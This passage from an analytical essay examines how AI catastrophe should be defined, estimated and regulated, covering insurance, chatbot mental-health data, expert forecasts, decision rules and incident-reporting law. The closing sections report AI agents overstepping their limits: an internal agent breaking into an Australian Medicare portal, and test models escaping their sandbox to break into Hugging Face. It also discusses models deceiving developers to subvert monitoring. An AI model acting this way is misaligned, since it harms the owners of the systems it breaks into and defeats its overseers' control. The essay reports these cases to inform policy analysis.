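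Insurers can also sell separate cover for shared failures. Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* defines a systemic event as one that harms many organisations "in a single act", such as an attack through a flaw in software that thousands of businesses use. Customers choose a separate limit for these events, much as they might add earthquake cover to ordinary property insurance. This groups harms by cause, under a rule the customer knows in advance.

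None of this shows how likely a correlated AI failure is. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in 2025, and the 144 respondents, nearly all of them underwriters, expressed only modest concern about the AI scenarios it analysed. They had little claims data and mostly gave opinions. Global Reinsurance reports that in June 2026 Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re said insurers wanted to know how often models fail and whether the failures could be correlated, which benchmark scores don't show. The exclusions are good evidence that insurers take correlation seriously, but insurers were also reacting to a steep rise in AI lawsuits, many of them about copyright.

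### Chatbots and mental health

Mental distress among people who talk to chatbots is the best-measured example of possible harm spread across one system's users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some people may be in both groups.

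These numbers measure how many distressed people use ChatGPT, not how many it has made distressed or failed to help. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will hear from many people in danger. The estimates are also uncertain, and OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can change them a lot. A detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of users would flag 800,000 people, more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. Clinicians who rated the chatbot's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

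Estimating harm from the number of people in distress requires knowing how often the chatbot responds badly and how often a bad response causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose it responds badly to 2% of the 1.2 million people, or 24,000 a week. If one in 1,000 of them dies as a result, the chatbot causes about 1,250 deaths a year, more than System A. If one in 100,000 does, it causes about 12, even though OpenAI's published share is the same.

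Courts consider whether a chatbot caused harm one person at a time. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. Even a clear verdict in such a case would not establish how many similar deaths there were.

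Newer research offers slightly better evidence on whether chatbots cause harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the health records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, such as stronger delusions. That is probably an undercount, because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots, though some of the 38 might have become worse anyway. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

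OpenAI's data are more informative about whether any such harms have a common cause. The company estimates that a single update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health problems such as psychosis and mania, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It also estimates a 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm, but from the improved model and additional safeguards together. If these estimates are right, most of the bad responses passed the repair test, since the same few changes to one service prevented them. Any deaths those changes would have prevented could reasonably count as a group, even though the people lived in different countries and had different illnesses. The size of the group would still be hard to estimate.

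### Cyberattacks with many attackers

AI-assisted cyberattacks do not even have a common developer. In *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* (Actuarial Review, 2025), the cyber analyst Matthew Berninger said that language models do not hit a thousand organisations at once. But he said that if an attacker who used to manage 10 attacks a week could manage 100, that "could start to look like an aggregation".

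Something like this happened in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The agency said the methods were familiar but had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring.

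Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total does not show how many would have happened without it. A breach report also gives little information about the damage, since one breach might expose ten customers and another ten million.

Of the four grounds, only a shared period would clearly combine these attacks. They had different attackers, victims and models, and no single repair would have stopped them all. Chubb's definition would group those that exploited the same flaw, but not a hundred separate break-ins by an attacker who had simply become faster. California's single-incident rule would probably treat them separately too. Governments can still respond to the total without deciding whether 830 breaches are one catastrophe. For example, they can promote good security practice, which the British agency said would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had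 seen.

### Risks that look negligible one at a time

System A poses a one-in-a-million risk to each user per year, which many regulators would ignore as de minimis. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that there is no sensible way to set a threshold below which risks can be ignored.

They first show that the threshold for a negligible risk has to depend on how many people are exposed. Peterson assumed that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible, but in an imagined population of 10²⁰ people, it would kill about 100 million. Someone therefore has to choose which population to use. If System A's users are divided into a million groups of 1,000, each group has a 99.9% chance of no deaths this year, so an official responsible for one group could reasonably ignore the risk. If all million officials do the same, together they ignore about 1,000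 deaths.

The alternative is to judge the risk for everyone at once. Lundgren and Stefánsson think this is correct in principle but impossible in practice. A regulator considering one chemical would have to include everyone it will ever affect and every other chemical that companies will introduce later. Ignoring small risks was meant to save effort, but this takes more effort than an ordinary assessment.

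They have a separate objection to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose two playground paints are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer. A rule that ignores tiny risks treats the paints as equally good, but the safe one is plainly better. Likewise, if System A's developer could remove a flaw at no cost, it should do so however small the risk to each user.

Terje Aven and a co-author replied that the de minimis principle is still useful for handling risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) answered them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* The philosopher Martin Smith has proposed ignoring outcomes because they are abnormal, roughly meaning they would need a special explanation, rather than because they are improbable. This might handle System A rather well. Language models are known to make mistakes, so a death from bad advice would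 need no special explanation and would still count under Smith's rule. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) give three arguments against his theory in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith responds to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and suggests ways to modify the theory.

Regulators can partly avoid the dilemma by setting a total allowable risk and dividing it up. Aviation authorities did this when they divided one allowance among each aircraft's possible failure conditions, which kept the small risks from adding up without limit. An AI regulator could similarly set a total for medical advice from all chatbots and give each developer a share. The argument against de minimis supports considering the total, but it doesn't show that the total is a single catastrophe, because it would apply equally well to a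 thousand unrelated small risks.

### Gross or net harm

Anyone adding up the harms from one system must also decide whether to subtract the harms it prevents. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo analysed more than 270 million of its cars' driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. For every 100 injury crashes that human drivers would have had, the gross count for Waymo's cars is therefore 18 crashes, while the net count is 82 crashes prevented.

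The case for a net count is that someone deciding whether to allow the cars is choosing between 18 crashes with them and 100 without. A regulator who looked only at the gross figure might ban the cars and cause 82 more crashes. Grouping harms by decision gives a further reason to subtract. If System A's 1,000 deaths belong together because they all follow from its release, any lives it saves follow from the release too. If its good advice prevents 3,000 deaths a year, the release results in 2,000 fewer deaths, and it would be strange to call that a catastrophe.

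But someone whose spine is broken by a Waymo car gains nothing from the 82 crashes that didn't happen, and nobody can say who would have been in them. Courts likewise don't let human professionals offset harm to one person with benefits to others. A surgeon who has saved 500 patients still has to answer for one she killed through carelessness. Scanlon's method of comparing people one at a time supports this rule, at least once the victims are known.

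A net figure can also hide harm that would be easy to prevent. If a simple correction would stop 10 of the 18 crashes, a company that refuses to make it is at fault, however badly people drive. And the figure depends on what users would otherwise have relied on. A chatbot that gives better medical advice than a search engine may give worse advice than a nurse.

Most of the insurance figures are gross, meaning that they do not subtract losses that AI might prevent. The Lloyd's Market Association did not ask its members about prevented losses, though it said they could be material. The Geneva Association (2025) likewise focused on the risks that generative AI adds and called the technology's overall effect on business risk uncertain. OpenAI's mental-health data also omit benefits, because the percentages do not show how many people sought help after talking to ChatGPT.

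Regulators need the net count most when they decide whether to permit a system at all, and the gross count most when they compensate victims or look for faults. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The cars could keep driving in cities, where the state had no comparable reason to stop them, while the company worked on the freeway problem.

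## Whether AI catastrophe is improbable, and whether the probability can be known

The 1% yearly chance that System B kills 100,000 people is an assumption of the example. Anyone who assesses a real system has to estimate that probability, and several of the tests described so far, including Keeney's comparison and Britain's limits on large accidents, depend on it. People who describe AI catastrophe as a low-probability event are also making an estimate, though they seldom specify a threshold or a period.

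### What 272 experts estimated

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

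For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses, and "severe" harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. System B's event would count only as severe.

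The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and organisations added no new precautions. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, had the highest figure, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. The experts estimated that practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce both to 12%. Even with these precautions, no risk fell below 5%, and three other risks stayed above 10%: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

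These figures do not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one disaster could belong to several categories. If the figures are taken at face value, that chance is at least 21.5%, the highest single figure. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, it would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this overall chance, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated.

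They also warn that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. Permanent authoritarian rule over the world, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The mismatch between the financial and death thresholds seems just as serious. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths values each death at $100,000, a tenth of the lowest value implied by the other thresholds in this reference. For unemployment, $100 billion comes to about $28 over five years for each of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. AI could easily cost workers that much. If experts gave this outcome only about an 11% chance, many of them were probably imagining something much worse than the threshold requires.

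The estimates have other weaknesses, most of which the study acknowledges. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no forecasting record, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it shows only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so it would be just as narrow if all the experts were wrong in the same direction.

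### Other forecasts and other thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about a much smaller catastrophe, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, which is about 4% a year if the yearly chance is constant. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, gave it 70%, and the median member of the public gave it 35%.

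The same institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament used a far higher threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The 2026 survey used the same threshold and asked people to imagine either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

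| Outcome caused by AI | Period | Who answered | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, in one event | to 2050 | experts, 2026 | 62% |
| More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or equivalent harm | 2025 to 2030 | Delphi experts, 2025 | at least 10% for each of 18 risks |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | to 2030 | experts, 2026 | 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid) |
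| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | to 2100 | experts, 2026 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | to 2030 | superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | to 2100 | superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | to 2100 | experts and superforecasters, 2022 | 3% and 0.38% |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | no date | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |

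Whether AI catastrophe is improbable therefore depends mostly on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. On these forecasts, an event about as deadly as the threshold in California's law is more likely than not by 2050, so it could hardly have the "very low probability" that Posner requires, though the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030 could. California's law has lower thresholds than the 2026 survey, because it also counts serious injuries and requires only $1 billion in damage, but it covers fewer kinds of event. The forecasters most often expected a major event to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure, and California's list excludes accidental errors under human supervision.

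Two of the forecasts look inconsistent. The 2026 panel gave one-in-four odds that the 50-death event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Combined with the 62%, that gives a chance of roughly 16%. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their death threshold was a million instead of 50 and their financial threshold was the same. They may have been more worried, but they could also count intangible harms and losses that accumulated over five years, while the 2026 panel had to imagine one event. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already caused more damage than that every year, so they clearly meant to include accumulated losses.

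Ordinary fraud shows how much that matters. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031, even if AI progress is slow. If losses rise steadily, they will total about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. AI would have to cause around 60% of those losses to do $100 billion of damage, and it could do so without any single event that anyone would call a catastrophe.

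### How far to trust the estimates

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the 2022 tournament had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, with prizes for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project involving 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave it a 0.12% chance.

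These answers differ by a factor of about 170, but the underlying disagreement could be milder. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide survival into four possibilities. AI might never become extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, powerful systems might have goals that leave people safe, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability is a product:

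P(destruction) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

where each f is the chance that one safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If all four are equal, a person who arrives at 20% thinks each safeguard has a 67% chance of failing, and a person who arrives at 0.12% thinks it has a 19% chance. Reasonable people could disagree that much about whether governments would ban a technology. The three philosophers argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out any significant risk. That seems right for someone who says the risk is zero. It is less clear for someone who says 0.12%, since being 81% confident in each safeguard isn't obviously unreasonable, unless one failure makes the next much more likely.

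The track record so far doesn't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given only a 9.3% chance to the result that language models achieved on MATH, a mathematics test, while experts had given it 21.4%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is some reason to raise the superforecasters' figures for catastrophe, because they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when asked to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070. But they could have underestimated AI progress without underestimating how often AI kills people.

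Experts also disagree widely about capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of experts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, though he expected it to be smaller among experts, which nobody had tested. An effect a thousandth as large would still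 change experts' estimates by a factor of a thousand.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer before the discussion was about 50%, ten times the median of the AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Reading that research may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read it.

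### What to do when nobody knows the probability

Stefánsson distinguishes four levels of knowledge. Astronomers can calculate the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth. With climate change, he thinks people can make comparisons, such as that a catastrophe is at least as likely as drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of ten balls. With existential risk from AI, people are merely aware that it could happen, and experts who give a number would readily accept that it is a guess. At the fourth level, people aren't aware of the danger, though they may suspect they have overlooked something.

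Keeney's definition works only at the first level, as Stefánsson objects. If engineers can establish only that the annual chance of System B's event is between 0.1% and 5%, its expected deaths are between 100 and 5,000 a year, and the definition cannot rank System B against System A.

One could loosen the definition and call B more catastrophic whenever its expected deaths are at least as high as A's and its possible death toll is larger. That would help if engineers knew the chance was above 1%, but not if they could only place it between 0.1% and 5%.

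Decision rules can work without an exact probability, even where that definition needs one. If System B also saves 1,500 lives a year, its expected effect is 1,400 lives saved at a 0.1% chance of disaster, but 3,500 lives lost at a 5% chance. Maxmin expected utility, a rule that evaluates each option at its least favourable probability, would therefore rule out System B. It would permit the system once engineers showed that the chance was below 1.5%, which gives the developer a reason to research the risk.

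Many people find this too cautious, and a softer rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If w is the weight on the best case, the rule accepts System B when

1,400w − 3,500(1 − w) > 0

or when w is above about 71%. But the formula can't tell a regulator how optimistic to be.

Maximin compares only the worst possible outcomes, so it would rule out System B even if the chance of its causing 100,000 deaths were one in a trillion. But if System B might help stop a pandemic that would kill a million people, the worst outcome of banning it is worse than that of releasing it, and maximin would favor release. A rule that depends this much on which outcomes people think of is a poor basis for regulation.

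Versions of the precautionary principle call for special care when science is uncertain and the possible harm is catastrophic, but their supporters disagree about what that care involves. Stefánsson also discusses waiting for better evidence, or choosing an option that is easy to change later. For an AI developer, that could mean keeping a model on its own servers instead of publishing the weights, because nobody can recall published weights. This advice works even for dangers nobody has thought of. With System B, though, waiting would lose 1,500 lives a year.

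### Heavy tails

Even good data on ordinary accidents may reveal little about the risk of the largest ones. Suppose AI incidents that kill 1,000 people have a 10% yearly chance, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an incident five times rarer. Incidents with 1,000 deaths then account for 100 expected deaths a year, those with 10,000 for 200, those with 100,000 for 400, and so on. If the series stops at a billion deaths, an incident of that size has a yearly chance of about one in 156,000, yet accounts for half of all expected deaths. If each step made incidents twenty times rarer instead, billion-death incidents would account for less than 1% of expected deaths. Decades of records might not be enough to determine which pattern is correct.

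Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed, or fat-tailed, when the probability of extreme results falls this slowly. Weitzman argues that uncertainty makes tails fatter. Suppose losses follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance of a loss above 6 is about 1.1%, compared with 0.13% if the standard deviation were known to be 2. The extra probability comes almost entirely from the possibility that the standard deviation is 3 and losses therefore vary more than expected.

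In his model, Y is the logarithm of future consumption, and what people would give up today to secure one more unit of consumption in the future is

β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where β discounts the future, E stands for the expected value and η measures aversion to risk. When people have to learn the spread of Y from limited data, the probability of very low values shrinks too slowly to offset the exponential, and the answer is infinite. Weitzman does not think society should give up everything. He makes the answer finite by putting a limit on how bad the loss of civilisation could be, and his results then depend heavily on that limit. He concludes that the more speculative the probability of an extreme disaster, the less safely people can ignore it.

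Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, replies that the badness of a catastrophe must have a limit, because "We are a finite species living on a finite planet." He also questions whether the small chance of catastrophe outweighs the harm climate change is likely to do. The likely harm includes tens of millions of deaths, and a 1% chance of billions of deaths also comes to tens of millions of expected deaths. He thinks catastrophe could matter much more than that only because trillions of future people would never exist, and many people doubt that failing to create someone is bad.

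His first point rules out the infinite result but doesn't resolve the worry behind it. The series of AI incidents above is capped at a billion deaths, yet the largest incident still accounts for half the expected deaths. His second point depends on the 1%. If the chance were 10%, expected deaths from the catastrophe would be ten times as high and would dominate. Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, thinks that Weitzman and fellow economist William Nordhaus disagree less about the climate evidence than about how economists should choose a probability distribution.

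Whether losses from AI have a heavy tail is unknown. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a system is safe until some variable, perhaps computing power, crosses a critical value and losses jump. Under certain assumptions, this produces a heavy tail. But the model contains no data, and the result depends on how losses grow beyond the critical value and how far the variable can go. The model describes one way heavy tails could arise, and is useful mainly to someone who can identify and monitor the variable.

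### How laws describe likelihood

American legislators have avoided setting a numerical threshold for probability. California's law and the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives both use the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", which leaves a court to decide whether 0.1% a year is enough. The bill's term for an emergency is "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is "present or impending", so it concerns how soon the risk arises and does not require a higher probability.

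The federal bill would test whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Licensed private assessors would apply the test to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The test is close to a rule of maximising expected utility, and it requires the probabilities that Stefánsson thinks nobody has. If System B saves 1,500 lives a year, it passes if the probability of catastrophe is 1% but fails if it is 5%. The assessors would have to propose their own methods for handling this uncertainty, and the Department of Commerce would approve those methods when it granted a licence.

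The test has two gaps that better estimates would not fix. First, if the benefits already outweigh the risk, the developer need not do more, even if a cheap safeguard would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%. British safety law would normally require any reasonably practicable precaution. Second, the test counts only catastrophic risk against the benefits. System A's thousand scattered deaths probably fall outside the bill's definition, so they would not count.

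The acceptable risk also rises with the benefits, without an upper limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) analyzes how high a probability of human extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. Under the bill, an assessor would have to answer a less extreme version of that question for each model, and people who disagree about the value of future generations would give very different answers.

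### Numerical limits

A limit could instead cap the risk directly. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals doing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk limits more principled than capability limits, because risk limits concern the harm itself, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, and for now base most decisions on the capability limits. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

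Researchers have since tried to improve the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Experts, some of them simulated by language models, estimate these quantities from benchmark scores, and a computer combines their estimates, including the uncertainty in each. An assessor can then see which step affects the result most and replace a guess with data. This method suits cybercrime because there are many past cases to check the estimates against, whereas a model of an AI escaping human control would have the same structure but hardly any cases.

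The table applies several tests to System B, assuming it saves 1,500 lives a year. The limit of 0.5% a year is only an illustration.

| | Chance of 0.1% a year | Chance of 1% a year | Chance of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Severity threshold of more than 50 deaths | catastrophic | catastrophic | catastrophic |
| Keeney's comparison with System A | no ranking | B is more catastrophic | no ranking |
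| Benefits outweigh the risk | yes | yes | no |
| Within a limit of 0.5% a year | yes | no | no |

Only the severity threshold gives the same result in every column, which is a good reason to define catastrophe by severity and leave probability for later decisions. Those decisions still need an estimate of probability, which the threshold can't supply. Saeri and colleagues think many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2% a year, and System B would stay below this rate even though it fails every British limit for large accidents.

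A regulator who sets a numerical limit also has to decide whether it applies to each developer or to all of them together, since twenty developers each allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack could together add about two. The regulator must also choose which estimate to compare with the limit. If developers could use their best guess, they would benefit from guessing optimistically. If they had to show that even the top of a reasonable range was below the limit, a developer that knew little about its model would have to learn more or reduce the danger before release.

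## What should trigger an incident report

Incident reports could replace some of the guesses about AI risk with data if developers report the right events. If legislators reused a definition of catastrophe and required a report whenever one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, the rule would miss all of System A's scattered deaths, and the developer would report System B's event only after 100,000 people had died. The EU's rule, which requires a report after a single death, would cover System A, but the report on System B would still come too late.

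### What ten quiet years prove

Suppose System B runs for ten years without its event. If the yearly probability is p and the years are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰. Statisticians commonly rule out a value of p if it would give the observed record less than a 5% chance. Solving

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 0.26. At 95% confidence, ten quiet years therefore rule out only a yearly probability above about 26%. System B's 1% is far below that, so its record would look clean. Ruling out 1% would take about 300 quiet years, and no model will stay in service that long.

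A regulator who starts out undecided learns just as little from ten years without a catastrophe. If she initially thinks annual probabilities of 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be correct, those ten years lower her confidence in the 1% figure from 50% to about 47%.

She could learn more from more frequent events that can lead to the disaster. Suppose System B can cause the disaster only if the model escapes its developer's control, and one escape in 200 ends in disaster. A 1% yearly chance of disaster then means two escapes a year, or about 20 in a decade. If the developer's new safeguards halve that rate, she should see about ten in a decade. Without any improvement, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing ten or fewer, so a count that low would be good evidence that the safeguards work.

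Counting escapes can show whether the danger is growing, which the record of disasters almost never can. But the count doesn't show whether one escape in 200 or one in 20,000 ends in disaster, and it gives no warning of disasters that start some other way.

Aviation has relied on reports of near misses for decades. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington to land hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's pilots, and a better warning might have prevented the crash. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting scheme, which is run by NASA because NASA has no power to punish pilots. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional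 violation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, likewise treats the reporter's anonymity and the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as important parts of the design.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, and the FRONTIER bill before the U.S. House of Representatives both require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The two texts list the same four kinds of incident, but with different conditions.

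| | SB 53 | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft | only if it results in death or bodily injury | always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | always | always |
| Loss of control of a model | only if it causes death or bodily injury | always |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | only outside a test designed to elicit this, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | same conditions |
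| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency |
| First official summary | from 1 January 2027 | by 1 January 2028 |

The injury condition makes the least sense for stolen weights. Thieves can copy a model without injuring anyone, and the harm may follow months later in a country where the developer cannot notice it. Officials can do the most in the first few days, when they might still trace the thieves or warn hospitals and banks. They lose that time if developers don't have to report a theft until someone is hurt. The federal wording is too broad, since "unauthorized access" could cover an employee who briefly opened the wrong folder by mistake.

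Deception is the only one of California's four kinds of reportable incident that works as an early warning, because it can qualify without anyone being hurt.

The September 2025 amendments that narrowed the state law also limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Business groups still objected that the 15-day reporting deadline was too inflexible, because a developer might not know all the facts by then. That objection is weak because the law lets a developer amend its report later. The federal deadline is much shorter, but a developer could also file what it knew by then and amend the report later.

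People can usually agree whether an injury happened, which is an advantage of using it as a trigger. Neither text defines "loss of control", and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to evaluate it. The institute warns that "critical safety incident" could have the same problem as a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A vague trigger is still better than one that excludes nearly every warning, but developers will need examples of what to report.

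The difference between the two texts could soon matter more, because the federal bill would stop states from imposing their own duties to report frontier AI incidents. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53 among the laws the bill targets. Congress would then set the reporting triggers for the whole country.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

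OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Coker (2026) reported the government's public disclosure on 24 September in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

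If the agent ran on a frontier model, the breach most likely fits none of California's four categories. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the damage was far smaller than a catastrophe. If OpenAI lost control of the agent, that injured no one. The agent broke into someone else's system, and there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI to do so.

Under the federal bill, the breach could well count as a loss of control, which does not require an injury. The agent did something its task did not call for, and OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find out. OpenAI could answer that the agent was still pursuing its task and that the company never lost the ability to stop it. But this narrower reading would exclude most of the early warnings that make the category useful, so the broader one seems better. If the broader reading is right, OpenAI had to report within 72 hours of 12 August at the latest,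 almost four weeks before it wrote to Australia.

Even then, the report would have gone to the US Department of Commerce. Neither text's reporting rules require notifying the victim, so Australia would have depended on American officials to pass the news on. A shorter deadline also would not shorten the 54 days between the breach and the date by which OpenAI had documented it, which only better monitoring could do.

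California had already faced a similar case in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's author, Scott Wiener, called the choice of a narrower law a mistake. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but that exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to elicit it. The attack did not qualify as a reportable loss of control because nobody had died or suffered a bodily injury.

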